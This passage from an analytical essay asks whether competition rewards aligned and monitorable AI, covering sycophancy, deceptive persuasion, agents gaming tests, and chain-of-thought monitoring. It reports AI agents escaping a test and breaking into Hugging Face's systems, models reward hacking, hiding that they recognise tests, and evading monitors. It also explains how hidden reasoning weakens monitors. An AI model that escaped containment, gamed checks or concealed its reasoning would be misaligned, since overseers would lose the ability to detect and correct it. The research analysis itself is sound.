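Nothing in the accord limits how fast labs develop or release models, and the politics around it favoured speed. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported support for more data centres alongside the safety commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Days later the White House launched a task force whose aims include keeping the United States ahead in AI (Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Ways to Make the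 New AI Task Force a Success*). On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. Audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but the extra safety work could also encourage them to go faster. If every lab in the model raised its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing, racing labs would increase their research share from 50% to 75%, since a month's delay would then prevent less harm. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

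The argument is persuasive about the accord as written, since the accord gives an auditor who finds a problem no power to stop a release. But Gan does not model what audits might reveal. If auditors told every signatory how capable the others' unreleased models were, firms would notice a rival's acceleration sooner, which restraint requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord does not require labs to publish audit results, so sharing this information would need a further agreement. Regular meetings between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, which Gan thinks the labs could reduce by keeping safety standards separate from any agreement on prices or output.

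### How fast can customers change?

AI can be released quickly but adopted slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions limit how fast AI spreads, however fast labs improve it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors.

Organisations doing dangerous work also have good reasons to wait. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

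Software companies, such as the one He and colleagues studied, have moved much faster. Once a company has reorganised its work around AI, it can often switch to a newer model within weeks, as the app developers in Fradkin's study did. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits therefore apply mainly to the first reorganisation and to work where mistakes are dangerous. Competition can also push customers to adopt AI sooner. A law firm that waits may lose clients to one that doesn't, but courts don't face this pressure because they have no competitors.

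Slow adoption by institutions does not protect against people who need nobody's permission to use AI. On the day a model is released, a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's network, years before the hospital trusts AI with a diagnosis. Even a short delay like Anthropic's can therefore be valuable for abilities that attackers can use immediately, if defenders use the time to fix their software.

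## Does the market reward AI with good values?

A hospital or bank that adopts an AI system also adopts whatever values the developer trained into it. The people who pay for the system see the effects of some of those values every day and may never see the effects of others, so the market doesn't reward all the values equally.

Value alignment has four parts: doing what the user asks, telling unwelcome truths, sparing third parties, and acting well in rare crises. A restaurant owner's AI assistant shows the first three if it books the supplier for Tuesday as instructed, warns that a planned second branch would lose money, and declines to write fake reviews of the café next door. The fourth hardly ever matters to a restaurant, but it could matter enormously if a general asked the same model to help with a coup.

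### Doing what the user asks

Users quickly notice when an assistant ignores their instructions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the agency to fix it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Suppliers have a reason to correct such faults, because customers experience them directly and can switch to another supplier.

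The incentive is less obvious when the provider profits from the user's mistakes. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor who can consult several AI models, each owned by a drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its owner's drugs. The researchers prove that the doctor can still do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model if her aims are close to a weighted average of the companies' aims.

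In symbols, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the doctor of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is within a small error of *u*(*a*, *y*) for every action and every set of facts. (Mathematicians say that the doctor's utility lies approximately in the convex hull of the providers' utilities.)

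Suppose a treatment brings the patient a benefit of *b*. Company A values it at *b*, plus 3 if it uses A's drug, and company B values it at *b*, plus 3 if it uses B's drug. The average of the two is *b* + 1.5 for either drug, so the companies' biases cancel and the average is higher for the drug that helps the patient more. If both companies' models misled the doctor into choosing the worse drug, a better choice would raise this average, so at least one company would gain from it and has a reason to tell her the truth.

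Now suppose that some patients need no drug. The average is then *b* for no treatment but *b* + 1.5 for either drug. Both companies want the doctor to prescribe something, so competition between them doesn't correct this bias. A third model, owned by an insurer that gains 3 when the doctor prescribes nothing, would remove the bias, because the average would be *b* + 1 for all three options.

Competition can cancel biases that pull in different directions, but not a bias that every provider shares. If every AI company earned more when people spent longer talking to its assistant, another company with the same incentive would not help a user who ought to log off and sleep.

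Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models can match a person's aims. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model reword it 100 times, and used each version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mixture of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. But the differences produced by rewording are largely random, so they cancel out more easily than biases from a shared commercial motive would. Mixtures of real models' answers to opinion polls also came closer to people's answers than any one model's did. This is better evidence, though it concerns models' opinions rather than companies' interests.

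The theory also assumes that the doctor knows how each model behaves. In one version, she tests them all and then signs a contract with the best. A patient who can't tell good medical advice from bad could not do this. And the guarantee covers only the user's own aims, so if the user wants to defraud someone, competition may provide a model that is very good at helping.

Users also want different things. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), finds that a similar condition protects every user if providers can tailor a model to each of them. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with open weights, the market can settle on models that reveal almost nothing useful. A provider may withhold information from everyone because some users would act on it in ways the provider dislikes. The sequel assumes that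 users can't change an open-weight model, but in practice they can retrain one, so the danger may be smaller.

### When the agent has other aims

An AI agent can waste its owner's resources even if the company that sold it wants to serve the owner well. In Pinter's model, the agent values both its owner's profit and a high score on some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It diverts computing capacity to that task until one more unit would be worth as much to the agent in expected profit as in score, which happens when *mπ* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*). Here *b* is the capacity it diverts, *π* is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that the owner expects to keep after accidents. The constants *ψ* and *b*₀ describe how much the agent values the score.

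For example, let *ψ* be 30, *b*₀ be 5 and *π* be 2, with no risk of accidents, so that *m* is 1. The agent diverts 10 units. If agents across the economy start to divert more, workers have less AI doing useful work alongside them, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable. If *π* rises to 2.5 as a result, this agent diverts only 7 units because prices have changed, even though nobody has caught it or changed its aims.

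Shared risk weakens this restraint. Suppose the diversion creates a 40% chance of an accident that destroys half of every firm's income. The owner then expects to keep 80% of the profit, which lowers the value of a useful unit to 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, and the agent goes back to diverting 10 units. The accident would reduce the firm's income but not the agent's score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. In some cases the economy has two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

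Owners can pay to check on their agents. But if every firm does this, useful work increases, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

Pinter asked frontier language models for realistic numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion and a single stable outcome. This is weak evidence, since nobody has measured how much real agents value a proxy score. Higher profits from useful work also restrain an agent only if it values profit to some degree.

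### Selection on AI systems

Pinter treats the agent's aims as fixed, but competition could also change which aims are common. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines with a slight bias towards building more of their own kind will spread unless buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves.

The result depends on how the penalty for a bias shrinks as the bias gets smaller. Suppose a bias of size *x* raises a machine's growth rate by *x*, but also leads to lower prices that reduce the rate by 10*x*². A bias of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the growth rate and subtracts 0.4, so it dies out. A bias of 0.05 adds 0.05 and subtracts only 0.025, so it spreads. A slightly larger bias can then spread in the same way among the remaining machines.

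*The Selfish Machine* objects to the general argument that competition will breed selfish AI. People choose which AI systems to copy, and they may choose docile and obedient ones, much as farmers bred calmer cattle. The paper accepts that AI that reproduces without human supervision could be very dangerous. For now, labs decide which models to train and which to retire, so breeding seems a closer comparison than evolution in the wild.

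But breeders can select only for what they observe. A farmer can see whether a bull is calm, but a developer who selects models for answers that seem honest may get either honest models or models that are good at seeming honest.

### Telling the user unwelcome truths

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small number of users tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released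 it because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later, too soon for lost customers to have forced the decision. The company says it acted because the model's behaviour did not meet its expectations. It also promised to block future releases over problems like sycophancy even when user trials look good. OpenAI therefore followed its own judgement over the clearest market signal it had, which pointed towards flattery.

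Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people say they want honest AI, but in the moment they reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or beliefs. They also recognise a commercial limit on honesty, since a user who asks for a sales pitch and gets scolded will switch to another assistant. As a compromise, they propose a model that writes the persuasive pitch but won't invent a customer's testimonial.

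Some users dislike flattery. In a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said that he had stopped using Google's Gemini because its flattery troubled him. MacAskill finds Gemini more flattering than its rivals, but he still uses it and skips the first paragraph of each answer. These are just two users, but their reactions show that the same fault can make one customer leave and only annoy another.

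When OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users demanded the old model back. MacAskill read many of their complaints and concluded that these users missed a friendly companion rather than a flatterer. If he is right, a lab could give people the warmth they want without the false praise. He worries more about subtle flattery, such as reinforcing a user's political views, which could persist after labs have removed the most blatant kinds. Even a subtle effect could matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put its audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them made a serious decision based on flattering advice, that would be 500,000 people.

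An honest model also has to admit when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. In late 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 30 and gives about 18 wrong answers, while the other guesses on 4% and gives about one. The first will look more useful to a user who never checks, because it answers 88 questions instead of 71, but a user who checks every answer will prefer the second. Under the earlier test of whether rivals are similar, this wide range in guessing rates suggests that competition has not fixed how honest a model must be about what it doesn't know.

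The market should reward honesty most where users soon learn the truth. A programmer whose assistant wrongly says that the code works will usually find out the same afternoon. Someone whose assistant praises a bad business plan may not find out for two years, and may then blame the economy rather than the assistant.

### Sparing third parties

When a company uses AI to write advertisements, the company is the AI's customer and the shopper is a third party. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them more deceptive. In three simulated markets, two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

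A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story, and a language model playing 20 different people chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the message that most of this audience preferred. One of their two methods also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows that method's results on material the models had not seen in training. Another language model judged which messages were deceptive.

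| Market and model | Contests won against its untrained self | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

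Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. More of the campaign statements also used populist language, and more of the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour.

The paper's summary oversimplifies the trade-off it reports. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs, as do its figures for elections. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate in contests, not increases in revenue. The 14% rise is relative and amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

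For sales, most of the gain can't have come from the deception that the judge detected. If a seller using the trained Llama model discarded every pitch that the judge flagged and lost all of those sales, its win rate would fall by at most 2.6 percentage points, and it would still win 53.3% of contests. A filter against false claims would therefore preserve much of the commercial benefit, at least if the judge catches most false claims. The argument is weaker for Qwen's social media posts, where discarding the flagged ones could remove up to 4.8 points of the 7.5-point gain.

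El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. The average rise in sales deception was 18%, down from 29%, and the rise in election disinformation was zero, down from 25%. The sales result therefore looks more robust than the election result.

They also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is good evidence that the persuasion worked on people too, not only on simulated shoppers. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they could not discover that a claim about it was false. The simulation also left out returns, reviews and lawsuits, which are most of the ways markets punish deception.

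The experiment also can't separate the effects of competition from those of seeking approval. Each model learned from comparisons between its own drafts, and a monopolist that wanted more sales could have trained it the same way. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a developer who rewards a model only for pleasing an audience will sometimes get a less truthful model.

The profit from deception depends on who can punish it. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and a cheated shopper can complain. By contrast, people harmed by a false news story usually have no contract with anyone involved and may never learn where the story came from.

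### A buyer that punished restraint

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

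On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei. According to the district court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to agree. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

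The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That case concerned a different law, the Supply Chain Security Act (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote in November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

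Losing the agreement cost Anthropic little. At its third-quarter rate, the company earns $200 million in about a day. The ban on contractors was a far more serious threat because it could have driven away customers with no interest in weapons or surveillance. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly. Evidently, a lab whose product customers badly want can refuse a powerful buyer and survive, at least for several months.

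By the counterfactual test, though, the refusal may have changed very little for the people it was meant to protect. In January Hegseth had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts, so its other suppliers would have to accept what Anthropic refused. By June the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, and the California ruling did not require it to keep buying from Anthropic. A large enough buyer can fix a property of the AI it buys even if the wider market leaves that property open.

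The dispute is imperfect evidence about market forces, since the district court found that the government mainly wanted to punish a critic. It was also about contract terms rather than the model's behavior. Anthropic could not technically enforce the two restrictions or directly see how the department used Claude. But a buyer that would not accept restrictions in a contract seems unlikely to accept a model trained to refuse an order.

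### Will competition wash out AI character?

An AI's character is its stable dispositions in situations that call for judgement. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a general who is planning a coup. He tells the AI building a new regiment to make the regiment loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI that obeys the law itself, but has no rule against creating lawless AI, would comply. An AI with a different character would refuse and report him.

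The main objection MacAskill and Davidson consider is that competition will override whatever character a developer chooses. Profit, public approval and military power may favour a narrow range of characters, perhaps very helpful or flattering ones, or models that every user can adjust. Users also limit how much character matters, because someone determined to seize power can ignore the AI's protests, divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks, or retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows what developers can achieve, and they give four replies.

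They argue that the constraints are loose because people often give an AI a task without knowing exactly what they want. Someone who asks how to vote may have only weak views and would accept many kinds of answer. The range of guessing rates and the variety among today's assistants support this reply. It is less convincing when a business supplies the lab's AI to users. A political party that offers voters a chatbot will certainly have a view on how it should discuss politics, even if the voters have none, and the party can write its own instructions.

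Another reply is that some changes bring large social benefits at almost no cost to the developer. Rare crises are the best example, since buyers hardly ever see how a model behaves in one. They do see false alarms. Suppose one request in ten million comes from a real plotter, and the model wrongly refuses one innocent request in 100,000. That makes 100 false alarms for every plot, but a user who makes 1,000 requests a year would meet one only once a century. If the model wrongly refused one request in 1,000, the same user would meet one every year and might leave. So a lab can train a model to refuse plotters without losing many customers if the model can recognise plotters accurately.

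This works less well when the buyer thinks ahead. The average customer doesn't care how a model would respond to a coup, but a general planning a coup does and can choose a supplier accordingly. Governments can be equally attentive. The Department of Defense objected to two restrictions that few other customers would have noticed.

The third reply relies on path dependence. People do not yet have firm expectations of AI, and the first systems they use will shape those expectations. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified when a model helps with something shameful, while people used to AI that is purely a tool may find refusals insulting. Developers would then build what people expect, and each generation of models would help train the next. This is plausible, because public attitudes to nuclear power and facial recognition have changed a lot. But nobody has shown that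 expectations of AI work this way, and the same process could entrench a bad character as easily as a good one.

MacAskill and Davidson's remaining reply is that work on character can smooth a transition that is coming anyway. As AI gets more powerful, governments will make demands about how it behaves. The US government won't want an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and China's leaders won't want foreign armies to have AI that would help to overthrow them. Labs could negotiate a character that all the powerful parties accept before a crisis forces them to, which MacAskill and Davidson call compromise alignment. In March 2026 they wrote that nobody felt these pressures yet, but the dispute with the Department of Defense, which reached a crisis that winter, suggests that some already existed. Months of emails and draft contracts between Amodei and the department ended in a blacklisting,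 which also shows how hard such a negotiation can be. This reply gives labs a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that an agreed character would survive competition.

### Customisation and open weights

All four replies are weaker if anyone can change a model's character. Labs that keep their models' weights private can limit such changes. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material through the company's own service, its system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales or social media engagement. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that public criticism could discourage labs from letting customers train away ethical constraints, but a lab can't take back weights it has already published.

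Customisation affects the four parts of alignment differently. It helps a model do what the user asks, as Collina and colleagues' sequel predicts. It also lets users choose whether to receive blunt criticism. It is mostly a danger to third parties, because the person adjusting the model is not the person at risk. Sellers can add a filter to keep a model's pitches honest, or spend a few thousand dollars retraining an open-weight model to make dishonest ones.

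In a crisis, a model's values can constrain the person giving orders only if that person has not had time to change the model. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. The commanders refused, the plotters could not find and train another elite unit overnight, and the coup collapsed. Similarly, a general who needed trucks by morning would have to use the model that already ran the army's logistics, even if it refused to help with coups. With six months and control of the army's computers, he could replace it with an open-weight model that would follow his orders.

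## Does competition favour AI that people can understand?

A developer can correct a bad value in a model only after finding it, and the model's answers may not reveal it. People can look for the reasons behind a model's behaviour in its written reasoning or its internal activity. They can also ask the company that uses the model to explain a particular decision.

### Who pays and who benefits

Leading models usually reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another AI model can read this text as it appears and alert a person if, say, a coding agent is planning to fake a test result. A model's internal activity is the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing each token. These numbers contain information that the model never writes down, but people need special tools to interpret them.

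When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. She might not learn this from ten pages of the model's notes. The bank can often find out without looking inside the model, by running the application again with one detail changed. If the model accepts her with an income $3,000 higher, she knows what income to aim for.

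| Kind of understanding | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The lab and its customers, through higher computing costs and slower answers | The lab, its customers and anyone a reckless agent might harm |
| Analysing internal activity | The lab or a specialist company, mostly through research | The lab, rivals that copy its published methods, and the public |
| Explaining a decision | The company that uses the model | The person affected, and any court that hears a complaint |

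### What a firm gains from looking

Labs have a commercial reason to find faults in their own products. A coding model that has learned to cheat on tests wastes training time and annoys customers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies such cheating and that detectors can pick it up efficiently in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in this result, but OpenAI, at least, seems to see value in its work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

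A lab can also win regulated customers by making its models easier to understand. A bank that has to give applicants reasons will prefer a model whose decisions it can explain. But if the bank can get those reasons by altering applications and running them through the model again, its business will do little to fund research on the model's internal activity.

The effect of liability is less clear. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A record of a model's reasoning could help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it could also show that the company ignored a warning. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise keeping fewer records, unless courts treated a missing record as evidence against the company.

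Other incentives lead firms to spend too little on understanding AI. Customers notice what a monitor costs but not the mistakes it prevents, as with other safety checks. A firm that helps prevent a disaster also gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a research programme would cost one lab $50 million and cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost each of five labs $2 billion and the public $50 billion. On average, the programme would save the lab $20 million, the five labs together $100 million, and everyone together $600 million. The lab would not pay for the programme alone, even though it would save the five labs twice what it costs.

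Companies may not use even the tools they already have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The failure to run the monitor could have been an oversight rather than an attempt to save money, but a company that expected to bear all the damage would have had more reason to check that it was running.

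### The price of readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it was cheating. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's written reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

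OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest with up to about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more compute for each answer and could be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the "monitorability tax".

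Suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and the small one writes 4,000 at a third of the price per token. The small model's answer is more readable but costs a third more. If the small model writes twice as fast, the customer also waits twice as long, a delay that OpenAI did not include. The real tax could be larger or smaller, since OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding.

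A lab doesn't have to pay the full extra cost of monitorability for every answer. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them made the model easier to monitor. A lab could reserve this for answers that look suspicious or matter a great deal.

Extra training may also make models easier to monitor. Labs have a reason to train models to write less, because every token costs money, but shorter reasoning can leave out what a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This improved monitoring both in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor and in models they had left alone. If it works as well on frontier models, labs would pay part of the tax during training instead of on every answer.

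### Reasoning without words

A model that reasoned entirely in internal states would not have to spend compute writing out its reasoning. Standard transformers can't do this for long. They pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so they have to write down a long calculation in stages and read it back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step.

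A looped transformer increases this depth by sending its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token. With 60 layers and ten loops, the state can pass through 600 layers between written tokens instead of 60.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) tested such a design on school mathematics problems. In a model with 3 billion parameters, hidden reasoning was about as accurate as written reasoning. It was 2.5 times faster than reasoning written as equations and 6.9 times faster than reasoning written as sentences. If a model spent 60 seconds reasoning in sentences and 10 seconds answering, the 6.9-fold speedup would cut the wait from 70 seconds to about 19, which customers would notice. But the model was much smaller than frontier models and the problems were easy. Earlier methods of hidden reasoning fell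 further behind written reasoning as models grew.

Labs could also have a model write down only some of its reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a model writes down only one step in every *L*. If *L* were 10, a monitor could read 10 steps of a 100-step calculation. A lab could keep *L* low and still gain some speed, but it would be tempted to raise *L* a little with each release.

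New architectures don't always make models harder to understand. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts and revises many tokens at once, and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. The paper warns that later models with hidden reasoning may not keep it.

### Better models write less of their reasoning

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping (recurrent depth) in GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. Yet in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company attributed the decline to Astra's greater capability, not to its architecture.

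OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of that explanation. It found that models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining, as measured by perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they scale.

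OpenAI has a reason to prefer an explanation in which its design choices are not to blame, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too large for capability alone to explain. But Anthropic has seen a similar trend. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Recent models have also been better at evading monitors in tests.

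Written reasoning can therefore become less informative even if no lab chooses an unreadable design. Competition pushes labs to improve pretraining, and better pretraining lets a model do more reasoning between written words. Avoiding looping is not enough to keep a model readable. A lab may also have to pay for longer reasoning, train the model to write more informative reasoning, or find another way to monitor it.

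### Is technical difficulty the tighter limit?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on explaining neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was concentrating on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going better. Tools that do this already support monitors Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

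*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal numbers into words. One copy of the model describes a list of these numbers, and another copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. A description can still be plausible but wrong, because training does not directly reward truth, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

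Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Competition may have contributed to both labs' decisions, since competing labs have reason to prefer quick results. But technical difficulty seems the better explanation, because both labs had tried the ambitious approach while competing, and a complete account of how their models work would have been very useful for fixing their products.

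Some researchers think the difficulty is overstated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied. Cammarata also found that changes intended to help image models learn had made their neurons easier to interpret, so work on capability can sometimes improve interpretability by accident. These estimates are preliminary, and even knowing what every neuron does might not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

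Technical difficulty currently seems to limit people's understanding of a model's internal activity more than competition does, though more research money might help. Incentives matter more for understanding its written reasoning, because the tools already work well enough to be useful. OpenAI had a monitor that would have caught the July break-in early, but it wasn't running. Explaining a decision to a loan applicant rarely requires a scientific breakthrough, so it depends mostly on whether the bank has a reason to make the effort.

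### Why a shift would be hard to reverse

A lab that had built its models around internal states would need much longer to return to written reasoning than the day it takes to switch a monitor back on, because it would have to train new models and adapt the software that runs them. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that groups of agents might also communicate in internal states because it is more efficient, and that switching back would then be a huge cost for AI companies. By then, the models might use concepts that people have no words for.

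Customers would add to the lock-in by building products that depend on fast answers. In the earlier example, a lab that returned to written reasoning alone would make its customers wait 70 seconds while its rivals' customers waited 19.

People would also lose evidence that might persuade them to go back. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without it, they could still have studied what the agents did but would have known much less about why they did it.

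### What a common commitment would need

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Its signatories included researchers from rival labs, but it set no limit on how much of that ability could be lost. OpenAI has since promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it has not specified, without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

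A commitment would be easier to check if it included a number, such as a maximum opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published an automated method for calculating an upper bound on a model's depth. A lab could cheat by letting its models write in a private code and calling it readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a definition that would rule this out. A step counts as readable only if the model was pretrained to produce text that people understand, and developers have not added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat the text as another kind of data. They also find that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, so a moderate cap would probably be a small burden for labs that keep standard designs.

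But a cap on depth might not have prevented Astra's decline. Labs would also have to agree on how much a monitor should be able to learn from a model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives labs a common starting point by releasing most of OpenAI's test datasets and the scoring code. An auditor would also need some unpublished tests, in case labs trained their models on the published ones.

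Auditors could also prevent false alarms. After the reports about Astra, Pachocki warned against a race towards AI that can't be monitored (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). If rivals had wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might have given it up too. An auditor could examine each lab's architecture in confidence and publish only its depth and test scores. Like a ceiling on capability, the commitment would also have to cover open-weight developers.

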